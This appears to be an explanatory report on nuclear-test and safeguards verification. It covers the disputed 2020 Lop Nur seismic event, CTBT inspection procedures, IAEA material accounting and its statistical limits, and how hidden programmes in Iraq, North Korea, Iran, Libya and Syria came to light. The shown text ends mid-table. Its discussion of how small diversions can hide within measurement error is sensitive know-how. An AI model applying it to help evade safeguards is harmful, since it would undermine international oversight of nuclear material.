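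On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that PS23, a seismic station in the CTBTO's own network at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had measured a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). The same day, the CTBTO said in a second statement that at 09:18 UTC the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, which were far too weak to establish the cause from these data alone (CTBTO 2026).

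The two CTBTO statements are compatible, because an event too weak to identify does not count as one that looks like a nuclear test. But the first gave readers the impression that the network had recorded nothing. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the CTBTO waited more than ten days to mention the two events.

Yeaw returned to Geneva on 23 February and said that the signals resembled past explosions more than earthquakes, and that they suggested a single charge, unlike mining blasts. He estimated the yield at 10 tonnes if the explosion was nuclear and unmuffled (AFP, *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal*, 2026). *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) points out that China's denials did not address the seismic events. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume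 its own tests, which President Trump had ordered in October 2025.

NORSAR examined the signal independently and found that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, which can be a sign of an explosion. It warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could not determine the location precisely. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

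Analysts also disagree about the 12-second gap between the two signals. The second signal could be a cavity collapsing, as probably happened after North Korea's 2017 test. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, interprets it that way and treats the pair as strengthening the American case. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that a pair of small earthquakes could look the same.

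The CTBTO's coordinates give little support to Rombach's reading. They put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, whereas an explosion and its collapse happen in one place, and Osugi notes that both points lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site. But a bearing error of only five degrees shifts a location by about 60 kilometres at that distance from the station. With data from only one station, the coordinates are too rough to be strong evidence for or against the reading.

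Satellite images didn't settle the question either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But they note that Lop Nur is large, that China could have used another part of it, and that a small test in a tunnel might leave no signs visible from above.

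Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June with the template method, knowing the date of the alleged test but not the hour. The official bulletin listed one event in the region over those days, an apparently natural tremor of magnitude 3.9 more than an hour after the disputed signal. Kitov found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, and most occurred at hours that suggest open-pit mining. Analysts have not reviewed them by hand. If most are real, small man-made tremors happen every day in that part of China, and one more is weak evidence of anything unusual.

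### How big was it?

For a magnitude of 2.75, the formula gives a first estimate of 10^((2.75 − 4.45)/0.75), or about 0.0054 kilotons (5.4 tonnes). If China had muffled the blast as effectively as the Americans muffled Sterling, the true yield would have been 70 times greater, about 380 tonnes, which was also Sterling's yield.

| Assumed muffling | From the formula | From the US estimate | From NORSAR's estimate |
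|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 3 to 15 tonnes |
| 20-fold (hard rock, low) | 110 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 60 to 300 tonnes |
| 40-fold (hard rock, high) | 220 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 120 to 600 tonnes |
| 70-fold (salt) | 380 tonnes | 700 tonnes | 210 to 1,050 tonnes |

The top row is uncertain by a factor of two or three. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude nearly doubles or halves the estimated yield, and seismologists derived the formula from much larger explosions, which many distant stations recorded.

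The rows below it are much less certain, because nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether there was a cavity. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suited to muffling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, which makes the 70-fold row the least likely.

Rombach argues that 200 to 400 tonnes is too much for the chemical explosions that the treaty permits, so the event was probably nuclear. But that range assumes the muffling that the Americans allege. Without muffling, the signal fits a few tonnes of ordinary explosive, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science, and the explosion would have been lawful.

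The public evidence slightly favors an explosion but gives almost no indication of whether it was nuclear. The United States may know more because its monitoring systems, including sampling aircraft, are better than the CTBTO's, but officials have not revealed whether they have any other evidence about the 2020 event. The National Research Council had warned that secrecy would limit the use of American monitoring in diplomacy. Outsiders also find it hard to judge a government's confidence when they cannot see its evidence. In 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

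### Why nobody could go and look

Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that better data from more stations could settle the matter. China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers, which surely recorded the event, but it keeps most of the data from outsiders.

The treaty has procedures for investigating suspected tests, but they cannot be used until it enters into force. A state that suspected a test could first demand an explanation, which the other state would have to give within 48 hours. It could also request an on-site inspection, based on the network's data, its own intelligence or both. The CTBTO's Executive Council would have four days to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to approve. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request, and the suspected state could not refuse them.

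Up to 40 inspectors could then search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across. They could fly over it, photograph it, listen for aftershocks, and sample air, soil and water for radioactivity. Later they could look for a hidden cavity by measuring gravity, electrical resistance in the ground and the echoes of artificial tremors. They could also drill if the Council gave further approval. An inspection could last 60 days and be extended by up to 70 more. The host could protect secrets unrelated to the test, for instance by covering equipment or keeping inspectors out of certain buildings.

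An on-site inspection at Lop Nur in the summer of 2020 would have had a fair chance of finding out whether a nuclear test had taken place. Inspectors would first have had to choose where to search, because the CTBTO's two locations are too far apart to fit into one inspection area. American intelligence might have pointed them to a particular tunnel. By 2026 most of the evidence had gone, since aftershocks die out within weeks or months and the xenon would have decayed completely. A cavity could still be there, along with long-lived radioactive debris that only drilling would reach. Near the detection threshold, sensors can pick up a suspicious event, but inspectors need prompt access to the site to establish what it was.

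None of these powers exists until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear facilities. Nine of them are not parties. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia remains a signatory but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify it in Russia and China. Signatories still have a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but nobody can send inspectors to check. An AI agreement that stalled in the same way would also lack its challenge inspections.

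Governments could open their test sites voluntarily. According to Rombach, the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites. In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball calls for similar measures and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the American accusations. Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, reported in August that Washington is using the accusations to justify preparations to resume its own testing.

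Funding has also become a problem. The United States normally pays about a fifth of the CTBTO's budget, and Rombach reported in August 2026 that its contribution for the year was still outstanding. That month the European Union warned that funding problems threatened the monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). The 500-tonne figure applies only when the stations are working. The public argument about June 2020 rests almost entirely on data from the Makanchi station, and if that station had been down that afternoon, outsiders would have had no signal to examine.

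## How do inspectors notice that declared nuclear material has gone missing?

Unlike the CTBTO, the IAEA can already send inspectors. By mid-2025, all but three of the NPT's non-nuclear-armed members had a safeguards agreement in force. Each plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, the state reports them to the IAEA, and inspectors visit the plant to compare the accounts with the material they find there.

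*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text for these agreements, commits the IAEA to timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. The agency's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, can report a state if inspectors can't verify that nothing was diverted. The text makes accounting the main method of detection, with seals and cameras as complements.

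### Amounts and deadlines

The model text does not define "significant" or "timely". In 1977, a group of outside experts advising the IAEA proposed numbers, and the agency adopted them as provisional guidelines. A significant quantity allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose during manufacture. The IAEA kept these quantities in its 2022 glossary, but the deadlines below come from the 2001 edition.

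| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, outside used fuel | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, outside used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Either material inside used reactor fuel | The same quantities | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

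Uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, typically about 4 percent of the uranium in power-reactor fuel, and at least 20 percent of highly enriched uranium. The deadlines for detecting missing material are longer when the material takes more work to turn into a weapon. Used fuel is so radioactive that extracting its plutonium takes a shielded chemical plant, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment. The IAEA may also allow more time in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

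Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had estimated that 3 kilograms of plutonium would be enough for a one-kiloton bomb even with little technical skill, and 1 kilogram with a lot. Cochran also finds it puzzling that the one-month goal is longer than the IAEA's own estimate of the time needed to make bomb parts. He considers that estimate realistic because, by his reckoning, the Los Alamos laboratory made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state with everything else ready could therefore finish the parts before a monthly inspection, and the goal deters it only if it isn't confident of getting that far unnoticed.

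### From the state's report to the inspector's count

Before any nuclear material arrives, the state sends the IAEA the plant's design, including where material will flow and where staff will measure it, and inspectors visit to check that the builders followed it. The IAEA then divides the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and, when necessary, everything inside.

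The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* sets out three kinds of report that the state sends for each area. Inventory change reports record arrivals, departures and other changes. The physical inventory listing gives the stock on hand at a stocktaking, and the material balance report compares that stock with the accounting records. The IAEA also matches shipments with receipts, including those between countries. If one plant reports sending 100 kilograms and the next measures 95, someone has to explain the difference.

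At the stocktaking, usually once a year, the operator measures all the nuclear material in the area. In a large plant this takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment first. Inspectors come during the stocktaking or soon after, check the plant's records against the state's reports, and then measure some of the material themselves.

Inspectors choose at random which items to measure. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. To steal 8 kilograms, a thief has to empty at least four of them. If inspectors test 44 cans, they have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four. If they test six, the chance is just over 20 percent. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90 and 20 percent as the "high" and "low" levels the agency used to plan such samples.

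A more patient thief might take 80 grams of plutonium from every can and replace it with something of the same weight. A quick check could miss a 4 percent shortage in each can, so inspectors need both quick tests of many cans and precise tests of a few. For the quick tests, they hold a detector against the container and measure the radiation coming through. For the precise ones, they send small samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna or to others in a network of 26. The IAEA also has a laboratory at the large reprocessing plant in Rokkasho, Japan. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, three non-proliferation specialists, object that the IAEA shares this laboratory with the plant's operator, who could tamper with the samples.

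The result of all this is a single number for each area, the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280, its books should show 520 at the end. If the stocktaking finds 517, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms.

The IAEA lists the ways it expects operators might hide missing material. An operator might overstate shipments, understate receipts, borrow material from another plant in the country during an inspection, replace fuel with dummies, or obstruct the inspectors. An operator might also take so little that the loss looks like ordinary measurement error, which the agency calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

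### Counting items and measuring bulk material

Fuel in an ordinary power reactor comes as assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods with the uranium sealed inside. Inspectors count the assemblies and check their identities, without needing to weigh them. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, so even one missing assembly warrants investigation. This method is called item accounting, and a register of AI chips would work the same way.

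Inspectors need to check that the items they count are genuine, because a dummy assembly might look right from a distance. They can recognise used fuel by the faint blue glow its radiation produces in the water of a storage pond. Inspectors have long looked for this glow with special viewers, and the IAEA has now authorised a partly autonomous robot that does so from the pond. According to the agency's annual report on safeguards, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the robot makes the check more accurate and exposes staff to less radiation.

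Other plants handle uranium and plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, which the IAEA calls bulk material. Powder sticks in cracks and corners, scrap piles up in forms that are hard to measure, and every scale and detector is slightly inaccurate. MUF is therefore almost never zero, even at a plant where no material has been diverted. It can even be negative, which means that the staff found more material than the books recorded.

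The uncertainty depends on the kind of plant. The IAEA expects 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant, 0.5 percent at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, and 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant. It expects 4 percent for separate stores of scrap and 25 percent for separate stores of waste. The agency derived these figures from operating experience in the 1970s and still lists them in its 2022 glossary.

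### A plant with eight tonnes of plutonium

In a reprocessing plant, staff chop up used reactor fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium. A large plant handles 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. With a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent, the plant's yearly plutonium balance is uncertain by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The 80 kilograms is a standard deviation. In about two years out of three, an honest plant's MUF would fall between 80 kilograms missing and 80 kilograms too much. To avoid accusing honest operators, the IAEA usually limits false alarms to 5 percent, so inspectors can raise an alarm only when the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. The chance of an alarm then depends on how much the thief takes.

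| Plutonium stolen in the year | Significant quantities | Chance that the balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | about 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | about 33 | 95% |

Stealing 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb, barely changes the odds of an alarm. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives 246 kilograms as the loss that inspectors would detect from the accounts 95 percent of the time at a plant of this size, slightly less than these round figures suggest. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms with the same confidence, the plant would have to cut its uncertainty to about 0.03 percent, less than a thirtieth of what the IAEA expects.

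Lowering the alarm level doesn't help much. At 8 kilograms, the system would catch more thefts, but it would also go off in almost half of all years at a plant where nothing was stolen. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the system off. False alarms also make it hard for inspectors to decide what to do about an unexplained loss. If they report a possible theft, they will probably be wrong, but if they wait for an explanation, they may miss their deadline.

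The IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot meet its original detection goal at large reprocessing plants through material accounting, and it adopted a looser goal based on what measurements could achieve. Shirley Johnson, who used to lead the agency's safeguards project for Rokkasho, said in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7 or 0.8 percent would leave the system far from able to detect the loss of a single significant quantity. Cochran concludes that a state with a large declared reprocessing plant could take one bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month undetected, unless someone informed on it.

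The weakness is serious but confined to a small number of plants. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium-fuel plants in the world. Only five were operating commercial reprocessing plants, some of them in countries that already had nuclear weapons.

### What happened at real plants

Large unexplained losses have occurred at several plants with modern accounting. At a plutonium-fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, 69 kilograms were unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle it. Its instruments could measure plutonium through the cabinet walls, but with an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent. That is about 10 of the 69 kilograms, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if the whole amount was in the gloveboxes.

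The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million on removing and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unexplained. Explaining most of the discrepancy took more than two years after the disclosure, although the deadline for this material is one month.

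An older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan said that, since 1977, the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than its incoming fuel was thought to contain. A few months later it cut the figure to 59 kilograms by attributing 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the fuel's metal casings, and 29 to radioactive decay into another element. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

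In Britain, a pipe at the THORP reprocessing plant leaked for about nine months before staff found the leak in 2005. By then, 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had collected inside the plant, containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than 20 bombs. Accounting staff were the first to notice a discrepancy, about eight months after the leak began, when they measured less material arriving than they expected from the shipping records. Several of the safety detectors weren't working. European Union inspectors, who had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA, had not raised the alarm either.

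None of these losses is known to have been a theft, and the IAEA has never accused Japan of diverting plutonium. The cases are evidence that accounting works slowly. At THORP it revealed the problem before the safety equipment did, but a thief with an eight-month head start would have had ample time to make a bomb. At Tokai the warning from the accounts was correct, but nobody could tell whether it was a false alarm until workers took the equipment apart. All three plants also had cooperative governments.

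### How seals, cameras and frequent accounts help

Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they don't need to measure it again as long as the seal is intact. Inspectors used to send many of the agency's seals back to Vienna for checking, but they can verify a newer type on the spot. They also use electronic seals. In some storage facilities, a laser curtain detects anyone who enters a protected area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask.

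The IAEA uses cameras to monitor places where material should not move, or should move only at known times, such as a fuel pond. Some send their data to Vienna, which helped the agency keep track of material in Ukraine when the war kept inspectors away. According to the agency's 2025 report, its cameras, seals and unattended detectors worked more than 99.9 percent of the time. Inspectors still have to review the images, but image-recognition software, which the IAEA has authorised at seven facilities in Canada, has greatly reduced the time this takes.

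Seals and cameras can also raise suspicion when nothing is missing. If an inspector finds a seal removed or tampered with, the IAEA treats it as an anomaly and investigates. A thief at the eight-tonne plant would therefore have to keep the loss within the measurement error and also get the plutonium past the seals and cameras. But much of a reprocessing plant is a maze of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that these devices cannot cover, so Kuperman and colleagues regard them as a useful addition to better accounting but no substitute for it.

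Near-real-time accounting means closing the balance far more often than once a year. If the eight-tonne plant closed its balance 50 times a year, about 160 kilograms would pass through it between closings. One percent of that is 1.6 kilograms, and inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms, which is less than one significant quantity. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar argument in 1990.

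The calculation is optimistic because it ignores the plutonium still inside the equipment. Staff can't clean out the plant every week, so they estimate that stock with detectors. One such system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6 percent. A slow theft is also harder to detect than a sudden one. Someone who took 160 grams a week would have 8 kilograms after 50 weeks, but each week's loss would be only a tenth of the weekly uncertainty. Inspectors can look for small losses that always go in the same direction, although a badly calibrated scale produces those too. The label "near-real-time accounting" also guarantees little, since THORP's operator and European inspectors had described the system there as fully operational in 2001.

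Johnson also recommended short-notice inspections at random times, so that a thief could not plan around a timetable. In 2014 Kuperman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet introduced them at Rokkasho.

Commercial secrecy limits all of these measures. The model agreement requires the IAEA to ask only for the information it needs and to avoid interfering unduly with a plant's work. When inspectors came to Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004, much of the equipment was behind walls and covers because Brazil wanted to protect its technology. Brazil reached an agreement with the agency later that year.

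### What the IAEA concludes each year

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications across 191 states. The agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

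That is little more than two visits per location a year, so the IAEA has to concentrate its effort. For each state, its analysts work out the possible routes to a bomb's worth of material and estimate how long each would take. They check routes that are quick or involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, most often and most thoroughly, while many low-risk sites get few visits.

The agency then draws a conclusion about each state. These were the results for 2024:

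| Conclusion | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use, with checks for undeclared material still under way | 61 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use, in states without an Additional Protocol | 31 |
| Particular materials and facilities remained in peaceful use (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 |
| Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the rules allow (the five nuclear-armed NPT members) | 5 |
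| No conclusion | 15 |

The Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The 15 states without a conclusion had an outdated arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. That arrangement excuses them from giving the IAEA an initial report of their nuclear material and suspends the agency's right to check.

The IAEA may inspect some declared plants less in the 75 states for which it has drawn its broadest conclusion. It reasons that stolen material is of little use without a hidden plant to process it, and that it would find such a plant. Kuperman and colleagues think this relies too heavily on the agency finding every hidden plant and on the state not sending the material to another country.

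For 2025, 75 states again received the broadest conclusion from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the EU (2026). The agency could draw no conclusion about declared material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, at several Iranian sites that inspectors had been unable to visit, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026).

The model agreement requires the IAEA to state the material unaccounted for (MUF) in every material balance area and its margin of error. The agency's public conclusions omit these figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much material could still be missing. The think tank FDD (2017) found that the IAEA had also cut technical detail from its yearly report to its Board on how well it met its quantity and timeliness goals.

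Even a perfect material balance covers only the material in the accounts. Miller pointed out that the operator of a declared enrichment plant could understate its capacity, bring in undeclared uranium after the inspectors had left, and enrich that uranium to reactor grade without causing a discrepancy in the accounts.

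## How were hidden nuclear programmes found?

Five members of the NPT (Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria) left serious nuclear work out of their declarations for periods of about three to twenty years.

### Iraq

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb.

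The inspectors had no mandate to search those buildings. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who went in after the 1991 Gulf War, explains that safeguards applied to declared material, not to whole sites. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere but had never done so, and there is no record of any government giving it a reason to ask for one in Iraq. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that the agency lacked both the political backing and the resources to look for secret sites before 1991.

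Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation. A machine sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different places. The United States had used the method for its first bombs and then dropped it as slow and inefficient, and Western analysts assumed nobody would go back to it. Iraq made it more reliable with modern computer controls. It could buy the parts openly because export rules didn't cover them. It ordered rough iron castings from Europe for the magnets and finished them at home.

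The programme was discovered partly by luck. During the war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at a large building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out of the building. Analysts guessed that it was a missile plant or a centrifuge plant. Centrifuges are the fast-spinning cylinders that most countries use to enrich uranium.

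A UN ceasefire resolution gave inspectors much wider rights, and when they reached Tarmiya in May 1991 they found the building stripped. But it had more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers, which supplied far more power than the kind of factory Iraq claimed it was would need. At about the same time, an Iraqi engineer defected and described the electromagnetic programme. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports at least three such defectors after the war.

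Reconnaissance had also spotted large discs, possibly magnet parts, which the Iraqis kept burying, digging up and moving. On 28 June, inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp where they expected to find the discs. The guards refused to let the inspectors in but allowed a few to climb a water tower, and they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the camp and photographed the magnets on the trucks while Iraqi security men shot at them. Nine days later, Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In September, acting on intelligence, another team found bomb design papers in central Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

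Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq's programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and cost perhaps $5 to 10 billion over a decade. Only eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya were running when the Gulf War began. If all 70 had worked as designed, they could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

### North Korea

American intelligence discovered North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor while it was under construction in the 1980s. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA start inspecting until May 1992, nearly five years late. It then declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990.

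The inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust inside the plant's gloveboxes. By July they had found contradictions, which *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes in detail. One test dated the plutonium by its americium-241, which forms as plutonium-241 decays. Chemical separation removes almost all the americium. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so roughly 5 percent of it turns into americium in the first year after separation, 9 percent within two years and 13 or 14 percent within three. The dust contained plutonium of several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

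Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. If both had come from the same fuel rods, they should have contained the same proportion of plutonium-240, but they didn't. North Korea said older waste had got mixed in, but that could not explain the glovebox results.

The agency knew that the declaration understated the plutonium, but not by how much. The extra plutonium might have been a few tens of grams from a small research reactor, or several kilograms from the larger one. Measuring the waste would have helped determine the amount, because more reprocessing leaves more waste.

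In September 1992, inspectors visited a possible waste building in North Korea and saw a single storey. Satellite images that the United States supplied later showed that the building had once had two. The North Koreans had piled earth around the lower floor, and trenches that might have held pipes had linked the building to the plutonium plant. At a second site, they had covered a waste store with earth and planted trees on top. IAEA staff showed the images to the Board of Governors, which had never seen such a presentation before, according to a training text from the American laboratory PNNL.

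North Korea refused access to the sites, partly because they were military and partly because the agency had used information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore the outside information (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). In February 1993, the Board backed a special inspection. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, calls this the agency's first attempt to use its right to special inspections at an undeclared location. North Korea rejected the inspection and announced that it would leave the NPT.

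The agency never resolved the question. In 1994 North Korea also unloaded the larger reactor's fuel so quickly that inspectors could no longer tell where each rod had been in the core, information that would have revealed the reactor's history. New activity at the tree-covered site could make checking even harder, according to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023). In November 2010 North Korea revealed an enrichment plant by showing it to visiting Americans, and American officials thought there were probably others (Congressional Research Service, 2013).

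### Iran

On 14 August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, said at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak (Carnegie Endowment (2012)). In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the analyst Jeffrey Lewis argues that American intelligence had already found Natanz and given the IAEA its coordinates, and that someone then leaked the discovery to the group. The group wrongly described the Natanz enrichment plant as a fuel factory. Many people believe the leak came from Israeli intelligence, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*.

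Iran did not clearly breach its safeguards obligations by building Natanz in secret, because its arrangement with the IAEA required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 the agency had wanted states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it, but Iran accepted this only in February 2003, when the agency's head visited the site.

The breaches emerged from older records. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003), another country confirmed after repeated enquiries that it had sold uranium to Iran, which then admitted importing about 1.8 tonnes in 1991 without reporting it. Inspectors also noticed that a cylinder of uranium gas was too light. Iran blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms, but in October it admitted using the gas to test centrifuges at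 the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran.

Iran had also written off some uranium in its accounts as lost in processing, then used it in experiments that it denied having done. It admitted some of these experiments after inspectors found depleted uranium in waste that should have contained only natural uranium, according to a second IAEA report from November 2003.

Iran at first refused to let the agency take dust samples at the Kalaye workshop. It agreed in August 2003, and the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in its declared stock. Iran said the particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts, which contradicted its earlier claim that it had developed its centrifuges by itself from published information. By November 2003 it had acknowledged 18 years of centrifuge work and 12 years of work on laser enrichment. By 2005 the agency had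 concluded that the evidence largely supported Iran's explanation for the highly enriched particles.

Iran declared another enrichment plant, near Qom, in September 2009. American officials said that Iran did so only because it knew they had found the site, but Common Dreams (2009) argues that American intelligence did not know why Iran had come forward.

In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors visited three undeclared sites in Iran, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found particles of processed uranium at all three (IAEA (2025)). Israel had publicly named Turquzabad as a secret nuclear store in 2018, after stealing an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. The inspectors did not sample for uranium at a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had thoroughly cleared.

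In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three locations were part of an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) names them as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and adds that Iran kept leftover material or equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Iran rejects the conclusion, and its Permanent Mission's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* argues that nobody has shown any diversion to military use.

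### Libya and Syria

Libya began secretly importing and experimenting with uranium in the early 1980s, while inspectors were visiting its declared research reactor. From the 1990s it bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. Lewis, drawing on a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, writes that American intelligence had recruited a member of that network, Urs Tinner, and left him in place to identify Khan's customers.

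In October 2003, Western governments had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where officials removed crates of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The Libyan government had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March, and in December it announced it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA learned of the work only then, and its inspectors reconstructed the programme's history with Libya's help.

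In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Seven months later, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, under construction with North Korean help since about 2001. By then, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from the Israeli missiles. In 2011, the IAEA judged that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

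| State | First clue | Later confirmation | Years before the IAEA knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Wartime bombing and reconnaissance, then a defector (1991) | Photographs of the magnets, seized documents and Iraq's admissions | About 9 |
| North Korea (plutonium) | Satellites for the reactor; IAEA samples for the false declaration (1992) | Satellite images of hidden waste sites; the amount remains unknown | About 3 |
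| Iran (enrichment) | Western intelligence, then an exile group (2002) | Supplier's records, dust samples and Iran's admissions | About 17 |
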